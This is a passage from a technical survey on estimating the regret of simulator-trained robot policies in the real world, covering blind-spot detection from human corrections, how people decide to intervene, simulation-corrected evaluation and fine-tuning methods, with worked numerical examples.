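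The predicted return is also probably too high, because the policy was trained in the same model that now evaluates it. Suppose a world model without rain predicts a return of 10 for the ramp, and the reference returns are 8 and −20. The score is then (8 − 10)/28 = −0.07, while the ramp's real return would give 0.04. The agreement on Walker2d is limited evidence against such errors, because more data improves both the model and the policy. The two curves would therefore tend to fall together even if the score did not separate good policies from bad ones trained on the same data.

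Xiong and colleagues support their approach with a bound:

regret ≤ 2R √(1 − exp(−C · I / (1 − γ)))

R is the width of the range of possible returns, I is the average discrepancy between the real and the predicted outcome of a step (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and C is the coverage ratio for the trained and the optimal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, C = 10 and I = 0.001, the bound is 159, although regret cannot exceed 100. A team also cannot measure I, because the model's prediction loss equals I plus the randomness of the real environment, which is unknown. Xiong and colleagues therefore track how much the loss changes as they add data and stop when it settles, though the model may still be wrong at that point.

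### When nobody can compute the optimum

The conditions that make these scores inaccurate are normal for physical machines. Wheels slip and weather changes, so a lucky return can be mistaken for evidence that the policy could do better. Sensors show only part of the situation, which makes the learned V less accurate. MaxMC and learnability also require repeated attempts at the same level, which a physical machine rarely gets.

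If a second policy earns more than π_sim under the same real conditions, the difference is a lower bound on the regret, but a high PVL or MaxMC is only a reason to look closer. A low score from any of these methods is weak evidence that a policy is good. In the key mazes, two agents that lacked the same skill produced a difference near 0, and a robot that never leaves the detour has a PVL and a MaxMC of 0 no matter how good the ramp becomes.

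A team can test a score before relying on it by building simulator tasks small enough to solve exactly, with random events and limited sensors like those of the real machine. The team can then run policies with known faults on these tasks and compare the score with the computed regret on each level. This comparison is needed because a score can improve training without estimating regret. If the score fails on these tasks, there is little reason to trust it on the real machine. Passing covers only the kinds of error the team included, so a simulator without rain can't test the score on a wet ramp.

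## Human judgement as a substitute for the optimal policy

A person who sees the delivery robot heading for a wet ramp knows it is making a mistake without calculating the value of any policy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2018 to use such judgements in place of the unknown regret. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) tests what happens when some of the original assumptions fail. In both papers, an oracle, meaning a person or program that can see the real state, judges whether the agent's actions are acceptable. A classifier learns from these judgements where the agent is likely to go wrong, so that the agent can ask for help there.

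### Acceptable actions and blind spots

The oracle consists of an acceptability function and a policy. The function A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in the real state s and 1 if it isn't. The oracle follows the policy when it demonstrates the task.

The agent never receives s itself, only an observation o, and many real states can look the same to it. An observation o is a blind spot if at least one real state s that looks like o has

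A(s, π_sim(o)) = 1

"At the foot of the ramp" is a blind spot for the robot because taking the ramp is unacceptable when it is wet. This would be true even if it rained only once a year.

In the experiments, a program plays the oracle. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train an agent in the "real" version of each task to obtain Q∗, and then define

A(s, a) = 0 if Q∗(s, a∗) − Q∗(s, a) < δ, and 1 otherwise

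where a∗ is the best action in s. The difference is the action regret, so the oracle rejects π_sim's action exactly where a comparator that sees the full state would find an action regret of at least δ. A real deployment has no Q∗. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover an error region from correct verdicts, not whether people can give correct verdicts.

The choice of δ makes the oracle strict or lenient. The strict oracle accepts only the optimal action, while the lenient one rejects only the worst 5 percent of possible mistakes in one task and the worst 30 percent in the other.

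An observation can be a blind spot even when the agent makes the best choice it can with what it observes. If the detour is worth only 6, a robot that can't see wetness is right to take the ramp, but taking it is still unacceptable when the ramp is wet, so the observation remains a blind spot. Retraining with the same sensors can't remove it, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and learn where it needs help.

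### Corrections and demonstrations

The oracle can provide evidence in two natural ways. With corrections, the agent follows its own policy while the oracle watches. The oracle stops the agent before an unacceptable action and names a better one, and any action it doesn't stop counts as acceptable. With demonstrations, the oracle performs the task and the agent compares each action with the one it would have chosen. The agent's choice counts as acceptable only if it matches the oracle's. In a variant, the oracle reviews each mismatch afterwards and decides whether the agent's choice was acceptable.

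Corrections and demonstrations correspond to the two forms of the performance-difference identity. Corrections sample the states that π_sim visits, at least until the oracle steps in. Demonstrations by an optimal oracle supply the states and actions of π∗_real that the reversed form needs, but they don't supply the Q^π of those actions.

Demonstrations usually take less effort, because nobody has to monitor the agent constantly. But a mismatch between the person's action and the agent's is weak evidence of a mistake. If a person steers around a chair on the left and the agent would have gone around it on the right, both may be equally good. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this "action mismatch noise".

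Corrections avoid that problem but share another, state representation noise, which arises because different real states look the same to the robot. The robot may therefore receive nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable label for the same observation. With corrections, one unacceptable label is enough to prove that the observation is a blind spot, but the robot can't be sure that an observation is safe, however many acceptable labels it receives.

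Suppose 20 percent of observations are blind spots, and the oracle objects on a share q of the visits to each blind spot and never elsewhere. After n acceptable labels in a row, Bayes' rule gives

probability of a blind spot = 0.2 · (1 − q)ⁿ / [0.2 · (1 − q)ⁿ + 0.8]

| Acceptable labels in a row | q = 10 percent | q = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 17.0% |
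| 100 | below 0.01% | 8.4% |

Twenty clean trips are good evidence against a 10 percent rate of wet trips, but weak evidence against a 1 percent rate. Ruling out a 1 percent rate with 95 percent confidence takes 299 clean trips in a row.

### From noisy labels to a request for help

In practice, nobody knows the 20 percent or q. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate them with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a form of expectation maximization that statisticians developed for combining unreliable judgements:

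1. Start with each observation's share of unacceptable labels as its probability of being a blind spot.
2. From these probabilities, estimate the overall share of blind spots and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate each observation's probability by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The algorithm fixes the rate of unacceptable labels for safe observations at zero when it learns from corrections, but has to estimate that rate when it learns from unreviewed demonstrations. In both cases it assumes that all blind spots have the same label rate. Suppose most blind spots draw an objection on 10 percent of visits, but a rare one does so on only 1 percent. After 20 visits without an objection, the algorithm will put the probability that the rare one is a blind spot at 2.9 percent, which is far too low.

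Ramakrishnan and colleagues then train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots in unlabeled observations from the features the agent can see. Confident labels get more weight in training. Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier could score well by labeling everything safe. To prevent this, they repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common. This makes the predicted risks too high, so they use a held-out 30 percent of the data to choose a threshold at which the share of predicted blind spots matches the estimated share. When the predicted risk exceeds the threshold, the agent queries the oracle and takes the action it returns.

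### Results in two games

In Catcher, a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. All the fruit is good in the simulator, but in the "real" version some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart. In Flappy Bird, a bird learns to fly high and swoop down between pipes. The "real" version adds copper pipes, where the agent loses 100 points for flying high, but it can't see what a pipe is made of.

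The table gives F1 scores for predicted blind spots in Catcher. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged observations that are blind spots) and recall (the share of blind spots that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 1. "Seen" observations appeared in the labeled data.

| Source of labels | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
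| Random states, verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Random states give by far the best map, but nobody can place a car in randomly chosen traffic situations to collect judgements. Demonstrations do worst with a lenient oracle because an expert player avoids bad fruit, so the recordings contain few of the positions where the agent would do badly.

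Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared the Dawid–Skene step with a majority vote and with no aggregation, using labels from mismatches. On random states, Dawid–Skene did much better than both, since the majority vote labeled most blind spots as safe. On demonstrations by a lenient oracle, it only matched the majority vote.

In Flappy Bird they measured what the maps are worth to an agent that can ask for help.

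| Method | Strict: reward | Strict: queries | Lenient: reward | Lenient: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

An agent that always asks follows the optimal policy, so the regret of π_sim is the difference between the first two rows, about 329 in the lenient runs. An agent using a map learned from corrections removed 58 percent of that regret while asking at 14 percent of its steps. The remaining regret, about 138, is more than the loss from one 100-point mistake.

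Reviewing the demonstrations made the lenient result worse than never asking for help. The review correctly found that the opening positions were not blind spots, since flying low and flying high were both acceptable there. The agent didn't ask for help, flew high, and reached positions that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, mismatches wrongly marked the opening positions as blind spots, so the agent asked for help in time. In Catcher too, the unreviewed labels mapped the blind spots poorly but led to a good reward, because they made the agent overcautious.

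Corrections have the opposite gap, because the oracle steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous positions. Those positions never get a label, so an agent that starts near one hasn't learned to ask for help. The 2020 paper uses the corrected runs to estimate where each rejected action would have led, then labels those positions unacceptable too. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent make its mistakes uncorrected. Adding corrections to a small set of demonstrations also raised the reward in both games.

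### Imperfect oracles and imperfect agents

The original method assumes that demonstrations are optimal in the real world and that π_sim is optimal in the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in Catcher. They used an imperfect oracle, which chose at random among acceptable actions, and an imperfect agent, which stopped training early. Each run used 50,000 labels.

| Oracle | Simulator policy | Accuracy of aggregation | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Queries |
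|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

The imperfect oracle nearly doubled the accuracy of the aggregation. With optimal demonstrations, some safe observations never produce a mismatch and others often do, so the algorithm separates these two groups instead of separating safe observations from blind spots. Random choices spread the mismatches over all the safe observations, which makes the blind spots easier to distinguish from them.

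But the reward fell, because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots are and set the threshold too high. When the researchers supplied the true share, the imperfect demonstrations gave a much higher reward than the optimal ones. A team doesn't know that share, so the researchers suggest using a third of the labels for optimal demonstrations to estimate it and the rest for imperfect ones.

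The imperfect agent's higher reward is partly an artifact of the game. An agent that mistakes bad fruit for good fruit does better if it is also worse at catching fruit.

The agent with the lowest reward has the best map in the table. F1 weights a missed disaster and an unnecessary question equally, while regret depends on the size of the loss. To reduce regret, a team would need to set the threshold by comparing the loss from asking a question with the expected loss from a mistake, which requires estimating how bad the mistakes are.

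### When people have blind spots too

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, drop the assumption that the human helper is reliable. They define blind spots separately for the agent and the human, as regions of systematic error where action regret exceeds a threshold. The agent trains in a simulator, the human gives demonstrations in a different part of the world, and the two then share control in the full environment. In the driving test, the agent has never encountered an ambulance and the human can't handle trucks.

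Here the agent's sensors do register ambulances, but the agent has learned to ignore them because the simulator had none. The method first fits a simple model of the human's choices to find out which features the human uses, and then keeps only those that add something to the agent's own features. It then labels the states:

- If human and agent differ in a demonstration and one of the newly found features is present, the state counts as an agent blind spot.
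- If they differ and no such feature is present, the state counts as a human error.
- If the human's predicted action would do much worse than the agent's in the simulator, the state counts as a human blind spot.

The method then estimates how common each kind of state is. Suppose 20 percent of the simulated states are human blind spots, 30 percent of the demonstrated states are agent blind spots, and the rest of both sets is safe for either. The estimate for the real world would then be about 60 percent safe, 15 percent human blind spots and 25 percent agent blind spots. This assumes that both data sets contain realistic proportions and that the human and the agent never fail in the same state. Two classifiers then predict the human's and the agent's risk in each state, and whichever has the lower predicted risk takes control.

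In both test games, this came close to the best possible hand-off between the two policies and did much better than either policy alone. Choosing the features carefully was essential. Trees were green in the driving simulator but red in the real version, so a method that used every feature treated red trees as a sign of danger and gave the human permanent control. The "human" in these tests was a second learning program, which could take over instantly without difficulty.

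Another complication is that a person's mistake can have several causes. Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, adds a model that infers from a few demonstrations whether a person erred because they failed to see something or for another reason, such as insufficient training.

### When no visible feature marks the error

All three methods assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. An agent that can't recognize an ambulance may still be able to use a vehicle's size or color. If the agent's observations are unrelated to the hidden danger, the classifier has no basis for deciding when to ask.

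Ramakrishnan and colleagues discuss a noisy feature that detects 30 percent of ambulances, which would let the agent hand over control only in those cases. For the robot, a sensor that detects 30 percent of wet ramps and never gives a false alarm would trigger on 3 percent of trips. Taking the detour on those trips saves an average of 0.03 × 28 = 0.84 per trip, which reduces the regret from 2.8 to 1.96.

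A missing feature does more harm in the joint method. If no available feature distinguishes ambulances, the human still pulls over for them but the agent doesn't. The method finds that their actions differ but finds no new feature, so it labels the agent safe and counts the demonstrations that should have revealed the blind spot as evidence of human error.

The Catcher experiments can't test the assumption because the game satisfies it by design. Bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the agent can see where the fruit is. Evidence from physical robots is less encouraging. *UniIntervene* (2026) used a failure predictor from earlier work as a baseline. The predictor used images from two cameras and a short history of estimated values, but its F1 score for predicting interventions was only 0.33 for inserting computer memory and 0.25 for folding a towel. The paper attributes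 this to failures that are hard to see in the images. A better classifier might extract more from the images, so the scores don't prove that the information was missing.

The agent's own uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for human judgement about when it needs help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show this in simulated driving. When the car ahead suddenly turns, the human sees a need to intervene, but the agent's uncertainty stays low. On a curve that the agent handles well, its uncertainty is high enough to trigger a request for help. They instead train a network to predict interventions. Its target is −1 for the human's recorded action and +1 for an agent action that differs from it by more than a set amount, and the network also learns to pass these values back to earlier states. In simulated tasks,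 this method achieved a 40 percent improvement in both human effort and learning speed over one based on uncertainty. But it treats any large difference from the human's action as a need for help, even when the agent's action is also good.

### How people decide to intervene

The simulated oracles object as soon as an action's regret reaches δ. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and took control when they saw fit, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. A separately trained reference policy for each task provided the value functions used as Q∗ and V∗.

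The robot's actions had almost the same relative value just before people intervened as at other times. The table shows how well three rules predicted interventions in held-out data.

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| The robot's action is suboptimal | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| V∗ has risen too little over the last k steps | 0.175 | 0.606 |

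Action regret predicted interventions only slightly more precisely than chance. Lack of progress did better, although most of its predictions were also wrong. Participants may have watched for stalled progress partly because the study's protocol described that as a reason to intervene.

Progress and regret are closely related. In these tasks, the only reward comes at the goal. Without chance events, the action regret of a step before the goal is V∗(s) − γV∗(s′), and adding these up over k steps, with the usual discounting, gives

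accumulated action regret = V∗(s_{t−k}) − γᵏ V∗(s_t)

The less V∗ has risen from a given starting value, the more regret has accumulated. People therefore seem to respond to a series of poor actions rather than a single one. An intervention at step t suggests that something went wrong during the last k steps, but labelling only step t may assign the mistake to the wrong state. A chance slip also lowers V∗, so people may also intervene after bad luck.

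The timing of interventions adds further noise. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot runs, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a robot to pass through many states. All the videos showed failures, so the test doesn't measure how often the operators would have stopped a good run.

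The human's correction is not a sample of the optimal policy either. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the correction had a higher Q∗ than the robot's action in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of cases. Reaching the goal would take on average 3.16 times as long after a corrective action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal. Participants used a simple hand controller, and the reference Q∗ is itself a learned estimate, so part of the difference may come from the controls and the measurement. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad actions.

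The choice of simulated human can change a study's conclusions. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their results with four real participants. A simulated human that reacts to stalled progress reproduced the ranking exactly, but one that reacts to suboptimal actions didn't. The blind-spot experiments use an oracle that reacts to suboptimal actions, so their comparison of corrections with demonstrations may not hold for people.

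### Acceptability and regret

If an oracle really did apply a known threshold δ, its verdicts would bracket the regret. Let ρ be the share of π_sim's visits at which the oracle rejects the action, weighted as in the performance-difference identity, and let G be the largest possible action regret. Each rejected action has a regret between δ and G and each accepted one a regret between 0 and δ, so

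ρδ / (1 − γ) ≤ regret ≤ [ρG + (1 − ρ)δ] / (1 − γ)

For the robot's single decision, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. With δ = 5, ρ = 0.1 and G = 28, the regret is between 0.5 and 7.3, and its true value is 2.8. This range widens over long tasks. For example, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, a policy can have a regret of nearly 10 even if the oracle never objects to it.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies this problem for policies that learn to avoid interventions. In its example, a supervisor stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. One policy learned to stay away from the ground, and so never landed. The paper measures how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in return among the policies with the fewest interventions. This difference is zero if the supervisor objects to every suboptimal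 action, but it may be large if the supervisor only prevents crashes. Similarly, someone who only guards against accidents would not object to the parked delivery robot, whose regret is 8.

Pronovost and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already contains some information about the task. In their simulations, this worked better than only avoiding interventions, especially when the supervisor rarely intervened. They didn't test the method with people.

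Real people don't have a known δ, and their standard may be unrelated to the best achievable return. An observer who hasn't thought of a better third route would accept the ramp on every dry day. A person may also reject a harmless action because it looks dangerous, or accept a slow one because the robot eventually reaches its goal.

*ReAP* (2026), a monitoring method for robot arms, learns from outcomes instead of human verdicts. It gives every step of a successful run a risk of 0. In a failed run, the risk rises evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. These labels are easy to produce and consistent, but they measure failure rather than regret. Sliding off the ramp counts as a failure even when the detour would have been worse, and a successful but needlessly slow trip gets a risk of 0 throughout.

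## Trials on real machines

Running π_sim on a real machine measures the policy's return, which is one of the two terms in the regret. Running a better policy gives a lower bound on the other term, V∗_real, which is at least as high as the return of any policy. Both kinds of trial are expensive, so researchers use simulators to learn more from each trial.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

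Robotics papers often report a success rate from only 20 to 40 real trials. If the true rate is 50 percent, 30 trials give a standard error of 9 percentage points. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, add a large number of simulated trials and use the real ones to correct them. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many cheap predictions with a few true measurements:

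1. Draw n + N situations at random from those the robot will face.
2. Run the policy in a simulated copy of each one and record the score f.
3. Choose n of the situations at random, run the policy there on the real robot as well, and record the score Y.
4. Calculate

estimated real score = average of f over all n + N situations + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

The last term, called the rectifier, estimates the simulator's bias and removes it on average, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

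In one test, a robot arm that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A complete success scored 1, and partial successes, such as a grasp without a clean release, scored less. With 60 paired objects, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulation underestimated the real average by 0.058. Another 700 objects, tested only in simulation, brought the overall simulated average to 0.175. The corrected estimate is 0.175 + 0.058 = 0.233.

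The 90 percent confidence interval had an average width of 0.160, compared with 0.187 using the real scores alone. To match that width without the simulator, the team would have needed over 25 percent more real data than the 60 objects supplied. Each object's real score was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 objects took 300 runs on the robot.

### When the correction helps

Additional simulated trials reduce the noise in the first term of the estimate but not in the rectifier, which depends on the n real trials. The method therefore helps only if Y − f, the difference between the real and simulated scores, varies less than Y. If the two scores are equally variable, their correlation must be above 0.5.

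Badithela and colleagues also tested π0, a general-purpose robot model they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each test in the table used 60 pairs.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of f and Y | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − f | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
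| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, π0 nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few failures.

For the delivery robot, a simulator without rain would not improve the estimate. Every simulated trip up the ramp scores 10, so the estimate is 10 plus the average of Y − 10, which equals the average of the real trips. A simulator that reproduced the weather of each trip would be much more useful. If it predicted every result exactly, 30 real trips plus weather records for another 2,970 would reduce the standard error from 1.64 to 0.16.

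The guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the extra objects from a simulation library. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the library objects are harder to pick up, the correction introduces a bias that the interval doesn't account for.

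In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in MetaFine, a system for testing robots on precise tasks. They reconstruct the workspace in simulation from a phone scan. Their robot, controlled by either π0 or a newer model, π0.5, had to grasp an object shaped like the letter E. For each model, they ran 1,000 simulated trials, three separate sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 further real trials as a reference. The table gives success rates in percent.

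| Model | Three sets of 20 real trials | Same sets after correction | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75, 55, 75 | 70, 66, 71 | 65.0 |
| π0 | 65, 65, 55 | 57, 57, 62 | 60.3 |

The correction reduced the largest error from 10 to 6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0. Some of this improvement is probably luck. The simulated and real results differed in 19 of the 60 paired trials for π0.5 and in 15 of 60 for π0. The variance of Y − f is therefore about 0.31 for π0.5 and 0.25 for π0, compared with 0.22 and 0.24 for the real results alone. By the criterion above, the correction shouldn't make an estimate from 20 trials more precise, and three sets are too few to measure the spread reliably.

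### A precise return and an unknown regret

An interval for V_real(π_sim), however narrow, cannot be used to estimate V∗_real, which may depend on actions that π_sim never takes. The hardware trials of SPOTA's policies have the same limitation.

No policy can score above 1, so π0's regret from the three easier positions, where it averaged 0.983, is at most about 0.02. The tomato policy has an estimated score of 0.233, so its regret could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.77. These limits apply only to what the score measures, so a robot that always succeeds but takes twice as long as necessary has no regret on this scale.

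π0 averaged 0.825 over four starting positions and 0.983 over three of them, so it averaged about 0.35 from the fourth. Finding out whether that position belongs in the error region requires trials of another policy from there, because a low return doesn't imply a high regret.

### The best policy anyone has found

If a policy π′ in the comparator class beats π_sim in real trials, the regret is at least V_real(π′) − V_real(π_sim). The difficulty is finding a good π′. A simulator can help find one even when the simulator's best policy fails in reality.

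In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm push a puck from the center of a surface to its edge. Policies that solved this task in simulation failed on the real arm, even when trained with varied friction and noisy observations. The researchers then compared two ways to continue training on the real arm, both using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct transfer started from π_sim and collected data with its current policy. The other method also collected data with 15 exploration policies that had been rewarded in the simulator for both doing the task and behaving differently from one another. The robot learned to solve the task in all 6 training runs with the exploration policies and in none of the 6 with direct transfer.

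If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a policy that reliably solves the task shows that V∗_real is close to 1. Because π_sim fails, its regret is also close to 1. One such policy is enough to show this, and the other five successful runs mainly show that the training method is dependable.

The failed runs converged to a suboptimal solution. Without the other method's results, a team could have mistaken it for the best the arm could do.

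Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The simulator is wrong only about what happens at the end of a long path, which the agent can follow only by choosing the first action every time. In the simulator, always choosing the second action is best, so π_sim never follows the path. Random actions help little, because even an agent that always acts at random completes a 20-step path only about once in a million episodes. But the simulator is right about the path itself, so an exploration policy trained in the simulator to reach the end also reaches it in reality.

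They prove that direct transfer with random exploration can need a number of real episodes that grows exponentially with task length. With exploration policies, the growth is polynomial, provided the simulator's one-step errors are below a certain limit. Unlike the simulation lemma, this result does not require a more accurate simulator to reach a smaller regret. The theorem explains why the method can work, but its bound grows with H¹⁶/ε⁸ for a task of H steps and a permitted regret of ε, so it is not useful for estimating how many trials the method takes.

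The theoretical version of the algorithm ends by running both π_sim and the newly learned policy in the real world and keeping the one with the higher average return. If the new policy has the higher average, the difference between the two averages estimates a lower bound on the regret of π_sim.

### Using the simulator's values in the real world

The simulator also provides V_sim(s), the value of π_sim in the simulator, as a possible substitute for V∗_real(s). Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use it to continue training π_sim on a real robot. From each state, their method (SGFT) looks for the actions that maximize the expected value of

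discounted real rewards over the next H steps + γ^H · V_sim(state after H steps)

Replacing V_sim with V∗_real would give the optimal policy for any H. The robot therefore only has to learn from real data how to act over the next H steps, while the simulator estimates the value of everything after that. In practice, SGFT adds γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s) to the reward for each step. Over H steps, these additions sum to the V_sim term in the formula minus V_sim at the starting state, and that last term doesn't affect the choice of actions.

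V_sim can be wrong and still be useful. Yin and colleagues call it "improvable" if every state has at least one action for which

reward + γ · (real average of V_sim at the next state) ≥ V_sim(s)

Suppose the simulator leaves out the friction in a motor-driven pendulum. A policy that applies the simulated torques to the real pendulum will fall short of the simulated next state, but a motor with enough power can reach that state by applying extra torque. V_sim is then improvable, even though the real pendulum needs different actions.

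If the condition holds, a robot that takes such an action in every state gets a real-world return of at least V_sim(s). V_sim therefore never exceeds V∗_real, so the return drop of π_sim is a lower bound on its regret.

The delivery robot's V_sim is not improvable, because it is 10 at the start and no real action is worth more than 8 to a robot that can't see wetness. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot slides off on the third step up the ramp. With H = 1, the robot compares a V_sim of 10 one step up the ramp with a V_sim of 8 one step along the detour. It keeps choosing the ramp however often it slides off, because V_sim doesn't change during real-world training. With H = 3, the comparison includes the −20, and the robot learns to take the detour.

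Yin and colleagues prove that if V_sim is improvable and within ε of V∗_real in every state, a policy that exactly maximizes the H-step objective has regret of at most γ^H ε. An earlier bound, which did not assume improvability, was of order γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H). With γ = 0.99 and H = 1, the factor multiplying ε falls from 99 to 0.99. For small H, the new bound is still nearly as large as ε, so it guarantees a near-optimal policy only if V_sim is accurate. The policy's actual regret may be much lower than the bound. For instance, if V_sim is too low by the same amount in every state, it still ranks the states correctly and the policy is optimal.

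A team can't calculate ε without knowing V∗_real, and checking improvability directly would take real trials in every state. But if V_sim is improvable and fine-tuning has succeeded, the new policy should earn at least V_sim from the starting state, which the team can test. If it earns less, either V_sim is not improvable or fine-tuning hasn't found the best policy for the H-step objective.

Yin and colleagues tested SGFT on a real robot arm with five tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Before fine-tuning, π_sim did poorly on all of them, as did policies from several direct-transfer methods, including training in randomized simulators and in simulators fitted to real data. SGFT reached a 100 percent success rate for hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70 percent for insertion within two hours. It also learned faster than standard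 fine-tuning methods and avoided the sharp, temporary drops in performance that those methods often caused.

These trials imply that the best achievable success rate for insertion is at least about 70 percent. Apart from sampling error, π_sim's regret is therefore at least 70 percentage points minus its own success rate, and the fine-tuned policy's regret is at most about 30 points. The fine-tuned policies for hammering and pushing have little regret left in success rate, although faster policies may exist.

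The best choice of H depends on the task. In tests where a second simulation stood in for reality, H hardly mattered for walking but had a large effect on inserting a peg into a hole, which requires more precise movements.

### Tuning the simulator for real-world return

The quadcopter test mentioned earlier used bilevel training, in which an outer learning process adjusts the simulator and an inner one trains the policy. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, derive the calculations for a general version:

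1. Train a policy in the simulator until it stops improving.
2. Use simulated data to calculate how the trained policy would change if the simulator's parameters changed slightly.
3. Run the policy in the real world and estimate how its return would change if the policy changed slightly.
4. Combine the two results by the chain rule and adjust the simulator in the direction that raises the real return.

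Step 2 is the new part. Let θ be the simulator's parameters, φ the policy's parameters and g(φ, θ) the gradient of the simulated return with respect to φ. At the end of training g = 0, and it must still be 0 after a small change in θ and retraining. This gives

change in φ per unit change in θ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ

so there is no need to retrain the policy for every possible adjustment.

The adjustable parameters can include the simulator's rewards. For the delivery robot, lowering the simulated reward for the ramp from 10 to below 8 would make the trained policy take the detour. But the real trips must include some detours, or the data in step 3 will not show that the detour is better.

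Anand and colleagues checked the method on a problem with three states and two actions and on a one-dimensional linear system with random noise. They ran each test from five different sets of simulator parameters, and the outer process converged on both problems. These tests support the formula, but they used another simulation as the "real" environment instead of a robot. The method needs a lot of computation for larger problems, and the simulator's dynamics and rewards have to be smooth enough to differentiate.

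Any increase in real return is again a lower bound on the original policy's regret. But like the quadcopter method, this one finds only a local optimum. A better policy may require a large change in the simulator's parameters, or a change to the simulator that its parameters can't express.

### Value models trained on robot data

A model that estimates from camera images how well a task is going could also substitute for V∗_real. Researchers developed several in 2025 and 2026, mostly for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and a written instruction as input. Most of these value models estimate progress toward completing the task rather than V∗.

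*ProgressVLA* (2026) learns to predict the completed share of a task from the instruction, the first image and the current image. It is trained on expert demonstrations, selected because they advance steadily toward completion. The score is therefore closest to the demonstrators' value function, but only loosely, because it is about 0.5 halfway through a demonstration whether the whole task takes ten seconds or a minute. If every demonstrator takes the detour, the score will still rise steadily along it, even if the ramp would be better.

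*RePO-VLA* (2026) scores a run by its similarity to successful runs of the same task, and illustrates the score with plots of a failed run and a run that recovers from a failure. The score doesn't measure the average return of any particular policy. A run that succeeds in a new and better way might get a low score because it doesn't resemble the earlier successes.

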